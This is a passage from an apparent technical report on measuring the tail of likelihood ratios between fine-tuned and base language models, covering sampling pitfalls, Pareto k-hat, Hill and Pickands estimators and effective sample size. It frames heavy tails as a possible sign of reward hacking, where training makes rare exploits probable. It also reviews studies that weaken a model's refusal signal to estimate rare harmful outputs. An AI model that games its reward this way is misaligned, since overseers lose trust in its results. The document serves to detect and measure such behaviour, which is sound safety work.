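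A chat template is the fixed text and special markers that a program places around a prompt. Both models need the same template; otherwise the ratio compares answers to two different prompts. The end marker is a particular problem when π0 has not been trained on chat data. If π0 gives that marker a probability of one in a million, the marker alone multiplies W by almost a million in every complete response from the fine-tuned model. The simplest fix is to use the model from immediately before the training under study as π0, since it has usually been trained on the template already.

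### Sampling settings

Programs often adjust a model's probabilities before drawing a token. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so temperatures below 1 favor tokens that are already probable. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) report in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that reinforcement learning systems often sample in these ways but ignore the adjustments when they compute probabilities.

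A user may not know that such settings are active. In Modular's inference software, the values in a model's configuration file apply unless the user overrides them. The returned log probabilities may also not reflect the settings. According to vLLM's *v1 guide*, this widely used engine returns log probabilities from the model's raw output by default, before any temperature or penalty, but users can change this with a flag.

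Truncation is the most harmful because it removes the rare tokens that an exploit is likely to need. In this invented example, top-p sampling from the base model with p = 0.95 drops token C.

| Token | Base model | Base model with top-p | Fine-tuned model | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.03 | 0 | 0.20 | 6.67 |

Fine-tuning made only C more probable, but C never appears in the sample, so no later correction can recover it. *Stale but Stable* (2026) avoids the same problem in training by setting the temperature to 1 and switching off top-p and top-k. A temperature other than 1 is less harmful than top-p or top-k because every token remains possible, and scoring the tokens at the same temperature gives the correct sampling probabilities.

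### Length limits

A large share of sampled responses can reach the length limit. In Wang, Steeves and Liu's experiments on a model with 2 billion parameters, about 30% of responses reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. The ratio for the tokens up to the limit is still valid, and it equals the average of the final W over all the ways the base model might have continued.

Discarding responses that were cut off at the length limit biases the average of W. If the base model reaches the limit 30% of the time and the fine-tuned model never does, W averages 1/0.7, or 1.43, over the remaining base responses instead of 1. Adding an end marker that the model did not write is also a mistake, because it multiplies W by the ratio of two probabilities that may both be tiny. Even with correct scoring, a length limit hides any exploit that would have appeared after the cutoff.

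### Numerical differences

Reinforcement learning systems commonly generate text with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. The two engines can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load the same weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares them on one sentence written by an 8-billion-parameter model. Most tokens had nearly the same probability in both engines, but at one position the most probable token was different. In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1 nat, which changes a ratio by a factor of about 2.7.

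The result of floating-point addition depends slightly on the order of the terms, so even the number of responses processed together can change the result. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) lists other causes of such discrepancies, including differences in numerical precision, differences in where the programs round, and compressed storage of intermediate results.

These errors can produce a heavy tail without any fine-tuning. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two engines on large numbers of sampled tokens. For an ordinary dense model, the differences clustered tightly around zero. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, the differences had a heavy tail, partly because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. After reinforcement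 learning, the mean square of the token ratio between the two engines was above 20 for the mixture-of-experts model, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

It is safest to score both models with the same program, precision and batch size. A useful control is to score one model twice, by the two routes that supply π and π0, since every log ratio should then be zero. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that replacing low-level routines in the training and inference engines can make their probabilities identical for every token. Storing log probabilities at low precision can still add errors. Yu and colleagues put the resolution of their stored log probabilities at 0.005. Over 1,000 tokens, errors of that size would add up to about 0.16 nats if their signs were random and to 5 nats if they all had the same sign.

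### Pooling prompts

W is defined for one prompt at a time, and prompts can differ enormously. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways. They estimated that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would give a harmful answer to one request with probability 1.3 × 10^(−7), and to its most effective rewording with probability 0.28.

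Pooling responses to many prompts mixes such differences into the tail. With the accurate pass-or-fail reward described earlier, W takes only two values for each prompt, yet the pooled base samples have k = 1/2. A pooled estimate therefore depends on the set of prompts as well as the training. Estimating the tail separately for each prompt avoids this problem if there are enough responses per prompt. If there are only a few, a comparison between two fine-tuned models should at least use the same prompts in the same proportions.

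### Base, fine-tuned or mixed samples

Suppose an exploit has a probability of 10^(−8) under the base model and 0.01 under the fine-tuned model, so its ratio is one million. The table shows what samples of 10,000 responses would contain.

| Source of the responses | Exploits expected | True mean of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 100 | about 10,000 |
| Half from each | 50 | about 5,000 |

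The standard use of Pareto k-hat assumes samples from the proposal distribution, so samples from the base model suit it and the usual thresholds apply. For example, k of at least 1/2 means that the importance weights have infinite variance. But a sample of 10,000 base responses has only a one in 10,000 chance of containing this exploit, so the diagnostic would describe only the ordinary responses.

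Fine-tuned samples contain the exploit many times, and a researcher can read the responses with the largest ratios. However, a power-law tail with index k under base samples has index k/(1 − k) under fine-tuned samples, so the usual thresholds do not apply. Base samples are used to test whether the base model's responses could substitute for the fine-tuned model's. With fine-tuned samples, the ratio instead measures how much training has raised the probability of what the model now writes, which may matter more to anyone looking for exploits.

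A mixture draws from both models, with a fair coin toss choosing which one writes each response. The probability of a response is then m = (π + π0)/2, so neither π/m nor π0/m can exceed 2. Weighting each draw by π0/m gives an estimate of an average over base responses. In the example, each of the 50 exploits has a weight of about 2 × 10^(−6). Adding these weights and dividing by the 10,000 draws gives 10^(−8), the correct base probability. Sampling only from the base model would take 10,000 times as many draws to produce one exploit on average.

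Because π/m cannot exceed 2, it has no heavy tail, so the tail of W has to be estimated from the weighted draws. A single coin toss must choose the model for the whole response. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities at every token. With equal shares, this caps each token's ratio at 2, but the product over a 100-token response is capped only at 2^100, or about 10^30.

### The mean is 1

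W averages 1 over base responses because the average weights each ratio π/π0 by π0, which leaves the sum of π. This sum is the fine-tuned model's total probability of generating text that the base model can also generate, so it falls below 1 if the fine-tuned model can generate text that the base model can't. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) uses the same identity for single tokens to calculate the variance of the ratio between two engines.

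Because this mean is finite, the true k under base samples cannot exceed 1. An estimate of 1.3 therefore points to a calculation error or a sample too small for the estimator, not an exceptionally heavy tail.

A sample mean far below 1 shows that the sample is missing texts to which the fine-tuned model gives much of its probability. In the top-p example, the mean of W over the sampled tokens is 0.82. The mean can also fall below 1 when the sampling is correct. The table shows how much of the mean comes from ratios below the level that one base response in 10,000 exceeds, if log W is normally distributed. The average of 10,000 sampled ratios would typically be about this size.

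| KL divergence (nats) | Part of the mean within reach |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 4.5 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.39 |
| 12.5 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 0.01 |

The sample mean can be close to 1 even when the sample misses important responses. The exploit in the earlier example contributes only 0.01 to the mean. If the ratios of ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error for 10,000 responses is also 0.01, so the shortfall from missing the exploit would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a sampling distribution that rarely reaches one side of a target region. Most batches contained nothing from that side, so the estimates of the chi-squared divergence were far too low.

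### The ratio has a maximum

A model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so if none of them has a base probability of zero, W cannot exceed 1 divided by the smallest base probability. This bound is too large to matter in practice, because no sample comes anywhere near it. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens. At least one of them must have a probability of 10^(−47) or less, so the bound is at least 10^47.

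An estimate of k = 0.7 therefore means only that, over the range the sample covers, the ratios behave like draws from a distribution with infinite variance. Larger ratios may behave differently, and a larger sample may give a different k. An estimate is easier to interpret when reported with its range, such as "between the top 5% and the top 0.1% of 10,000 base responses".

### Sampling from altered models

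Safety researchers use the same ratios to estimate how often a model produces rare harmful output. An output with probability 10^(−6) appears on average once in a million responses, so they sample from an altered version of the model that produces it more often. If p and q are a response's probabilities under the original and altered models, the estimate is the sum of p/q over the harmful responses, divided by the total number of responses sampled. This estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

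The weight p/q is the inverse of W, with the altered model in place of the fine-tuned one. Large weights therefore come from harmful responses that the altered model writes too rarely. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, earlier applied importance sampling to the simpler problem of estimating the chance that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice.

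Angell and colleagues tested full responses to 313 harmful requests on five safety-trained models. When the Llama model always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. They made altered models by weakening an internal signal associated with refusal, then brought each one closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching to the original partway through a response. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

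The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10^(−4). The direct samples contained 10,000 responses per request, too few to check much smaller estimates, such as the 5 × 10^(−12) reported for one request. An estimate that low could also mean that the altered model missed the most likely routes to a harmful answer.

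Yang and colleagues split the estimator's error into two parts. With N responses, the variance divided by the square of the true probability is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of the altered model's responses that show the behavior. D is the chi-squared divergence between the two models' distributions over those responses, and it is zero when the altered model has raised all their probabilities by the same factor. With r = 1/2, D = 0 and 128 responses, the typical error is about 9% of the true probability. For a probability of 10^(−7), direct sampling would need over a billion responses to do as well. If D is 100, the error grows to about 125%, even though the behavior is just as common in the sample.

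Their method changes the model's weights to make the behavior more common, while a penalty keeps the altered model from concentrating on a few versions of it. The program monitors the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative as the weighted sample, and adjusts the penalty accordingly. They tested the method on more than 300 events, with models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−7) that depended on particular tokens appearing, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation needed to train the altered model. On the smaller model, estimates from 128 responses were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Because these events had independently calculated probabilities, the test is stronger at this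 level of rarity than a comparison with direct sampling.

The same estimator can measure the base model's probability of producing a suspected exploit. It adds up 1/W over the responses sampled from the fine-tuned model that contain the exploit, then divides by the total number of responses sampled. The result will usually be too low if the base model also writes the exploit in ways that the fine-tuned model has almost stopped using.

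Other methods avoid likelihood ratios. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model and allocates more of those samples to promising partial responses. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend a 4-billion-parameter model with a version that has lost its tendency to refuse. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, then extrapolate the trend to the original model.

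They used the results to separate requests that the original model answered at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered. Their method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses and beat importance sampling. However, their importance sampling drew every response from the fully altered model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues used to bring the two models closer. The test also measured how well each method ranked the requests, not how accurately it estimated their probabilities.

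## Estimating the tail index from a sample

Only a small part of any sample comes from the tail, so an estimate of k depends on the few dozen or few hundred largest ratios. These are enough because, for almost every distribution, the values above a high threshold approximately follow the same family of distributions. Fitting that family to the largest ratios estimates k without modeling the rest.

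### The generalized Pareto distribution

Choose a threshold u, keep only the ratios above it, and record each excess y = W − u. Suppose W has a power-law tail, so that the chance of exceeding w is a constant times w^(−1/k). Among the ratios above u, the share with an excess greater than y is then

((u + y)/u)^(−1/k) = (1 + y/u)^(−1/k).

The constant cancels. If W has an exponential tail instead, the share is exp(−y/σ), with the same σ at every threshold. If W is uniform up to some maximum, the share falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. All three are cases of the generalized Pareto distribution:

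share with an excess above y = (1 + ky/σ)^(−1/k), or exp(−y/σ) when k = 0.

The shape k is the tail index, and σ sets the scale. The power law has a positive k and σ = ku, the exponential tail has k = 0, and the uniform distribution has k = −1. When k is negative, the tail is bounded and ends at an excess of σ/|k|.

In the 1970s, Pickands and, separately, Balkema and de Haan proved that for a very wide class of distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. This is because the limiting distribution must stay in the same family when the threshold rises further, and the generalized Pareto is the only continuous family that does. If the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution with shape k and scale σ, the excesses over u + d follow one with the same k and a scale of σ + kd.

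The theorem requires the largest value in a sample, suitably rescaled, to converge to a limiting distribution as the sample grows. Most textbook continuous distributions meet this condition, but some likelihood ratios do not. If a model copies its base except for one exploit, W takes only two values and has no smooth tail to fit. Vehtari and colleagues treat the condition as a working assumption because users can rarely check it.

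### Pareto smoothed importance sampling

The method of Vehtari and colleagues starts from S ratios, computed on S draws from the source distribution.

1. Sort the ratios and set M to the smaller of S/5 and 3√S.
2. Take the largest ratio outside the top M as the threshold u.
3. Fit k and σ to the M excesses over u.
4. Replace the M largest ratios with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, none larger than the largest original ratio.
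5. Report the fitted shape as k-hat, with a warning if it is above 0.7.

Anyone who wants only the tail index can skip step 4, which exists to make weighted averages more stable.

A larger M reduces noise but includes ratios from the body of the distribution, where the generalized Pareto form may not hold. Under the rule, M is a fifth of the sample for up to 225 draws and a decreasing fraction of larger samples.

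The table shows two sample sizes for the earlier exponential reward, with λ = 1 and a KL penalty of β = 2. W is then exactly Pareto with k = 1/2, and the probability that it exceeds w is 1/(4w²).

| Quantity | S = 1,000 | S = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| S/5 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 3√S | 94.9 | 300 |
| M | 95 | 300 |
| Share of the sample | 9.5% | 3% |
| Threshold u | 1.62 | 2.89 |
| Scale σ = ku | 0.81 | 1.44 |
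| Middle replacement value | 2.29 | 4.08 |
| Largest replacement value | 22.4 | 70.7 |

The thresholds are typical values, and the replacements assume a perfect fit. In order from smallest to largest, the replacement with rank z is

u + (σ/k) × [(1 − (z − 1/2)/M)^(−k) − 1].

In nine out of ten samples of 1,000 draws, the largest original ratio is between about 9 and 70. The value that replaces it varies less between samples because it depends on all of the 95 largest ratios.

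For step 3, Vehtari and colleagues use Zhang and Stephens's 2009 method, which replaces the search over two parameters with a search over one, θ = σ/k. For any given θ, the k that makes the data most probable is the average of log(1 + y/θ) over the M excesses. The method tries a range of θ values, spaced according to a weak prior based on the data. It then averages these values, weighting each in proportion to how well it fits the data, and computes k from that average. The method is fast and needs no tuning.

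One adjustment then pulls the result toward 0.5, as if the sample held ten extra tail observations with that value:

k-hat = (M × fitted k + 5)/(M + 10).

A fitted k of 0.9 becomes 0.77 with 100 draws, 0.86 with 1,000 and 0.89 with 10,000. Two models with equally heavy tails can therefore get different k-hat values just because their sample sizes differ.

The estimate also depends on whether the input is ratios or their logs. *Pareto smooth tail function to Pareto smooth the tail of a vector*, a help page from the Bayesian statistics project Stan, lists a setting for log weights that is off by default. A user who supplied log ratios without turning it on would measure the tail of log W instead of W, and the estimated tail index would be close to 0 for any power-law tail.

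Vehtari and colleagues use three pairs of distributions to show how much k-hat can change as the sample grows. Two of the pairs involve Student t distributions, which are bell-shaped with power-law tails. In all three pairs, the source is narrower than the target and shifted to one side. The last column below gives the index that k-hat would approach in an unlimited sample, calculated from the distributions' formulas.

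| Target and source | k-hat, 100 draws | k-hat, much larger sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and normal | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| t with 20 and with 21 degrees of freedom | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| t with 7 and with 8 degrees of freedom | 0.64 | −0.28 | 0.13 |

At 100 draws, the three tails look the same. In the larger samples they differ widely, but none of the estimates is close to its limit. The last estimate indicates a bounded tail, although the ratio has no maximum. For whole responses, the gap between k-hat and its limit can be far larger because the log ratio adds up over many tokens.

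### Which averages are finite

The tail index determines which powers of W have a finite average. For any positive power p, the average of W^p is the integral over all w of p × w^(p−1) times the chance that W exceeds w. In the tail, the integrand behaves like w^(p − 1 − 1/k), so the average is finite only if p is less than 1/k.

| If k is below | then under base samples this is finite |
|---|---|
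| 1 | the mean of W |
| 1/2 | the variance of W, which equals the chi-squared divergence |
| 1/3 | the third moment of W |

W has mean 1 over base responses, so its variance and the chi-squared divergence both equal the average of W² minus 1. The average of W³ over base responses equals the average of W² over fine-tuned ones, so the variance of W over fine-tuned responses is finite only if k, measured on base responses, is below 1/3.

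*Ordered Policy Optimization* (Cho and Xu, 2026) gives error bounds for averages weighted by likelihood ratios under two of these conditions. If k is below 1/2, the chance of missing the true value by more than a fixed amount falls at least as fast as 1/S, where S is the sample size. If k is below 1/3, it falls at least as fast as 1/S^(3/2). A tenfold larger sample cuts the bound by a factor of 10 in the first case and about 32 in the second. Both results also require the weighted quantity, such as a reward, to have finite moments of a high enough order.

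When k is between 1/2 and 1, the sample average still converges, but its typical error shrinks like S^(−(1−k)) instead of 1/√S. Moving k from 0.49 to 0.51 makes almost no difference at practical sample sizes, although the variance is finite at 0.49 and infinite at 0.51.

### The cut-off of 0.7

Since the change at 1/2 is gradual, Vehtari and colleagues looked for a practical limit instead. They simulated averages of Pareto ratios, with the largest ratios smoothed as in step 4, and recorded how many draws they needed for an acceptable error. An error of about 10% required close to 10^(1/(1−k)) draws.

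| k | Draws needed | Increase in draws that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | about 4-fold |
| 0.6 | 320 | 6-fold |
| 0.7 | 2,200 | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | 1,000-fold |

Solving the same formula for k gives 1 − 1/log10(S), the largest acceptable k for a sample of S draws. This limit is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, 0.75 for 10,000 and 0.8 for 100,000.

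A second problem is that smoothing makes the variance finite but adds some bias, which outweighs the random error at every sample size when the tail index is above 0.7. The usual standard error measures only the random error, so it is too small. Stan's *loo glossary* therefore uses the lower of two limits, 0.7 and the one for the sample size. The resulting limit is 0.67 with 1,000 draws and stays at 0.7 above roughly 2,200 draws.

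The software adopted these limits, which are based on sample size, in February 2024. According to Stan's change log *loo 2.10.1*, earlier versions of the method called a k-hat below 0.5 good, from 0.5 to 0.7 ok, from 0.7 to 1 bad, and above 1 very bad. A k-hat of 0.6 from 100 draws was "ok" under the old scheme and is "bad" under the new one, so published labels are comparable only if they follow the same scheme.

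In *Pareto-khat diagnostics*, Vehtari simulated 4,000 draws from each of five t distributions with true tail indices from 1/3 to 1. Standard convergence checks looked good for all five, even the one with no finite mean. The standard errors also looked reasonable, because any finite sample has a finite variance. Only k-hat, the estimated tail index, singled out the three distributions with infinite variance. When Vehtari kept just 400 draws, the limit for k-hat fell to 0.62, and the estimate for a distribution with a true index of 0.67 narrowly exceeded it at 0.64.

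These limits are calibrated to the error in an average. Vehtari and colleagues derived them from simulated distributions and tested them on ordinary statistical models. They describe the factor of 10 in their formulas as an ad hoc choice. Neither the simulations nor the tests involved a proxy reward or a measure of response quality. A k-hat of 0.8 from 10,000 base responses means those responses are a poor substitute for responses from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on an accurate reward with a weak KL penalty can produce the same value. Nobody has calibrated 0.7, or any other value, as a threshold for detecting reward hacking.

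The closest precedent for using k-hat as a warning sign comes from cross-validation, where the ratio compares a fitted model with the same model fitted without one data point. Stan's glossary notes that very high values often indicate a misspecified model, outliers or mistakes in data processing. In a study of 105 protein data sets, Vehtari and colleagues found 352 data points with a k-hat above 0.7 under a model with normal errors, and 53 under a model that tolerates outliers. Each k-hat in this setting corresponds to a particular data point, so an analyst can inspect the points with high values and decide what is wrong.

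### The Hill and Pickands estimators

The Hill estimator, from 1975, is simpler and more common outside importance sampling. Number the ratios from the largest down, so that W(1) is the largest. The estimate is

(1/M) × [log(W(1)/W(M+1)) + … + log(W(M)/W(M+1))].

The Hill estimator of k is the mean of the M largest log ratios minus the next largest log ratio. It relies on the fact that if W follows a Pareto distribution above a threshold u, then log W − log u is exponentially distributed with mean k. The Zhang–Stephens formula for k gives the same estimate when θ equals u. The Hill estimator therefore fits the same distribution as the Zhang–Stephens method but assumes that σ = ku, which is true for a pure power law.

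If the assumption holds, the Hill estimator is much more precise. The table gives approximate standard errors for a true k of 1/2, calculated from standard large-sample formulas.

| Estimator | About 95 tail values | About 300 tail values |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Generalized Pareto, maximum likelihood | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Pickands | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The Zhang–Stephens method performs much like maximum likelihood. With 1,000 responses and a true k of 0.5, an unadjusted estimate could easily be 0.3 or 0.7, so comparing two models requires larger or repeated samples.

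Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, examine the more dangerous error of mistaking a heavy tail for a light one. For exactly Pareto data with k = 0.5, their rate formula implies that a Hill estimate from 95 tail values falls below 0.35 in fewer than one sample in 200. Among estimators that use the same top values and do not depend on the unit of measurement, none can reduce this risk faster than a rescaled Hill estimator without more bias, and the Pickands estimator does strictly worse. They also show how small errors in k grow in extrapolation. If W has a minimum of 1, estimating k as 0.4 instead of 0.5 lowers the estimated chance of a ratio above one million from 10^(−12) to 10^(−15).

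These results assume a power law, and the Hill estimator fails for other distributions. *On Asymptotic Properties of the Separating Hill Estimator* (2015) points out that every logarithm in the formula is positive, so the estimate is always positive. It therefore can't indicate a bounded tail, even for ratios that have a low maximum.

The other failure is bias from the choice of M. *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators* (2026) gives the standard conditions for convergence to the true index, which are that M grows without limit and M/S shrinks to zero. It adds that the bias is not negligible in practice and has led to many corrected versions.

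Best-of-n with n = 1,000 is an extreme example, since no ratio can exceed 1,000. In a sample of 10,000 base responses, the response with the i-th highest reward has a log ratio of about log(1,000) − i/10, so the Hill estimate from the M largest ratios is about M/20. The estimate is 0.5 with M = 10 and 15 with M = 300, although k cannot exceed 1 under base samples. Plotting the estimate against M reveals the problem, because the line rises steadily instead of staying roughly level as it would for a true power law.

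The Pickands estimator, also from 1975, uses only three of the sorted ratios:

(1/log 2) × log[(W(m) − W(2m)) / (W(2m) − W(4m))].

For a generalized Pareto tail, the spacing between W(m) and W(2m) is about 2^k times the spacing between W(2m) and W(4m). The Pickands estimator uses this relationship to estimate k. According to Li and Polak (2024), in *Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator*, it converges to the right value for positive, zero and negative k, and the estimate doesn't change if every ratio is multiplied by a constant or has a constant added to it. The Hill estimate also stays the same under multiplication, but it changes when a constant is added.

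The estimate has a large variance because the formula ignores almost all of the tail. The formula can also divide by zero, since W(2m) and W(4m) may be equal if a base model often gives the same short answer.

Li and Polak study a version that replaces each sorted ratio with the average of all values at least as large. Its variance in large samples is about 0.15 to 0.45 times the original's. However, the theory requires k below 1/2, and the variance advantage disappears as k approaches 1/2. This version therefore offers no improvement for the heavy tails that someone looking for reward hacking would want to find.

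### Effective sample size

Effective sample size (ESS) is older than k-hat and easier to compute. For S ratios it is

ESS = (sum of W)² / (sum of W²).

ESS equals S when all the ratios are equal and is close to 1 when one ratio is much larger than the others combined. If W has finite variance, ESS/S under base samples approaches 1/(1 + chi-squared divergence) as S grows. ESS therefore measures how uneven the ratios are overall, while k-hat measures how quickly large ratios become rarer as their size increases.

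The two can disagree widely, as two invented samples of 10,000 base responses each show. In sample A, 1,000 responses have ratios spread evenly between 0 and 20, and the other 9,000 have ratios near 0. This would happen if fine-tuning confined the model to a tenth of what it used to write. In sample B, 9,700 responses have a ratio of about 0.99, and the other 300 have ratios above 1 that follow a generalized Pareto distribution with k = 0.8 and σ = 0.08. The largest ratio is about 18.

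| Measure | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| ESS | 750 | 9,600 |
| ESS as a fraction | 7.5% | 96% |
| Generalized Pareto k, 300 largest | about −1 | about 0.8 |
| Pickands, m = 75 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Hill, M = 300 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Sample A has a poor ESS and sample B an almost perfect one, but k-hat indicates a bounded tail for A and is above the 0.7 limit for B. The Hill estimator gives nearly the same estimate for both. It cannot be negative, as A's bounded tail would require, and it misses B's heavy tail because the ratios start near 1 while σ is only 0.08, a tenth of the 0.8 needed for a pure power law.

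Sample B resembles the situation in the hypothesis, with most ratios near 1 and a small fraction in a heavy tail. Its ESS is high, but in a sample of ten million from the same distribution, the ESS would typically be below 30% of the sample size. That percentage would keep falling toward zero as the sample grew, because the variance is infinite.

At 10,000 draws, ESS correctly reflects how accurately the average is estimated. The excesses over 1 contribute only about 0.012 to a mean of 1, so missing them all would cause an error of about 1%. The formula for the required number of draws gives 100,000 for k = 0.8, but it assumes that the whole distribution is Pareto. Vehtari and colleagues note that the requirement also depends on the scale σ, which k-hat does not measure. Reporting k-hat together with the share of total weight above the threshold would show whether a heavy tail carries much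 of the fine-tuned model's probability.

ESS is also misleadingly high when a sample contains none of the large ratios. Vehtari and colleagues cite a warning by Chatterjee and Diaconis that variance-based measures depend on the same estimate whose accuracy they are supposed to check. Vehtari and colleagues present k-hat as a measure that avoids this circularity, but it is no better than ESS at detecting ratios missing from the sample.

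### Large ratios without a heavy tail

Training programs often monitor a cruder quantity, the share of ratios outside a fixed band. The practice comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses data from a slightly older version of the model. For each action, PPO computes the ratio of the new version's probability to the old version's. A typical setting gives the new version no further credit for pushing a ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Cho and Xu argue that counting the ratios outside this band is a poor way to judge whether an average is reliable.

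Their example is a linear-quadratic control problem, a standard exercise in which a controller keeps a fluctuating number close to zero. At each step the controller draws an action from a normal distribution whose mean is proportional to the current state. Large actions and large states both lower the reward, and every relevant quantity has an exact formula.

Suppose the new controller has the same mean action as the old one but a wider spread, and let z be the old controller's action measured in standard deviations from the mean. The ratio is then

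W = √(1 − k) × exp(kz²/2), where k = 1 − (old variance)/(new variance).

Under the old controller, the probability that |z| exceeds a falls roughly as exp(−a²/2), so the probability that W exceeds w is roughly w^(−1/k). The constant k in the formula is therefore the tail index.

Cho and Xu chose a new controller with k = 0.49, whose standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of the old one. With equal means, about 35% of the ratios fall inside the band, 50% are below 0.8 and 15% are above 1.2. Yet the variance of W is finite, about 2.6, and the ESS is about 28% of the sample. In repeated simulations, estimates of the improvement clustered closely around the true value when k was well below 1/2 and spread out as k rose past 1/2.

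Cho and Xu describe the estimator at k = 0.49 as "securely" within the finite-variance range, which is too strong. The fourth moment is infinite once k reaches 1/4, so the sample variance is unreliable at 0.49. The distinction between large ratios and a heavy tail still holds, and a simpler case shows it more clearly. If fine-tuning removes half of the base model's responses and doubles the probability of the rest, every ratio is 0 or 2. All of these ratios are outside the band, but the distribution has no tail because no ratio exceeds 2.

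The band also fails in the opposite case, where every sampled ratio stays inside it but the KL divergence is arbitrarily large, as in earlier work that Cho and Xu cite. Applying the band to every possible action instead of only the sampled ones would not help, since Cho and Xu prove that only the unchanged controller satisfies that rule in their example.

They also fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the ratios from ordinary PPO training on six simulated robots. The k-hat values ranged from 0.47 to 1.00, with four of the six between 0.47 and 0.67. The fit was worst for the robot with the highest k-hat, where the correlation between fitted and observed quantiles was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the robot with the lowest. PPO's clipping does not prevent such tails because it limits how much large ratios can raise the training objective, not the ratios themselves. These ratios compare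 single actions under successive versions of a policy, so their k-hat values are not comparable with those for whole responses measured against a base model.

Cho and Xu's proposed training method controls the tail directly. It sorts the ratios in each batch, selects the extremes with the same rule for M, and gives each extreme a target from a generalized Pareto distribution with a chosen k. When they raised the chosen k from 0.33 to 0.49, then 0.70, the measured k rose on all six robots. For one, a simulated ant, it rose from 0.24 to 0.39, then 0.56. The reward was the same in all three settings, so the differences in the tail came entirely from the training method.

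## Why long texts look heavy-tailed

Long responses tend to produce a high k-hat even when the true tail index is zero. The log ratio is a sum over tokens, so it varies more as the text gets longer. W is the exponential of this sum, so moderate variation in the log ratio becomes very large variation in W, and a few thousand values of W look like draws from a power law.

### The log ratio as a sum

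If the log ratios of a response's T tokens each have standard deviation σ and are uncorrelated, their variances add up to Tσ². The standard deviation of log W is then

s = σ√T.

Suppose σ is 0.1, so fine-tuning typically changes a token's probability by about 10%. An increase of one standard deviation in log W then multiplies W by 2.7 for a response of 100 tokens, 20 for 900 tokens and 148 for 2,500. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with slightly outdated samples, warns that this sensitivity can make the weights heavy-tailed and let a few responses dominate a training update.

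*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies how the log ratio depends on length, because a fixed limit on W affects long responses more often than short ones. The paper proves that the log ratio, after subtracting its mean and dividing by √T, approaches a normal distribution as T grows. The proof treats the model as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. Here the state is all the text in the model's context window. There are so many possible states that a real response visits almost none of them, so the theorem gives little assurance about texts of a few thousand tokens.

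Their measurements are more informative. Across 217,454 responses from a training run on math problems, the standard deviation of the log ratio was roughly σ√T, with σ = 0.0304. The distribution was very close to normal within two standard deviations of the mean and had slightly heavier tails beyond that. But these ratios compare successive versions of the model during training, not the fine-tuned model with its base. A full run combines many such updates, so σ for W is probably larger.

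The measured average of the log ratio doesn't fit the theory. If a ratio is lognormal and averages 1, its log must average −s²/2, which for σ = 0.0304 is −0.46 at 1,000 tokens and −4.6 at 10,000. Mao and colleagues instead found averages small enough to treat as zero. Numerical noise could explain the difference, since errors of similar size in both sets of probabilities would widen the spread of the log ratio without lowering its average. Some of the measured σ may therefore come from the software rather than from training.

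### The lognormal ratio

If log W is normal with standard deviation s over base responses, then W is lognormal. Since W averages 1 over those responses, log W has mean −s²/2, so s determines the whole distribution. Over fine-tuned responses, log W is normal with the same standard deviation, but its mean is +s²/2, which is the KL divergence.

For any power p, the average of W^p over base responses is exp(p(p − 1)s²/2), which is finite, so the true tail index is 0 no matter how large s is. A σ of 0.1 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.005 nats per token, or 0.5 nats for 100 tokens and 12.5 nats for 2,500.

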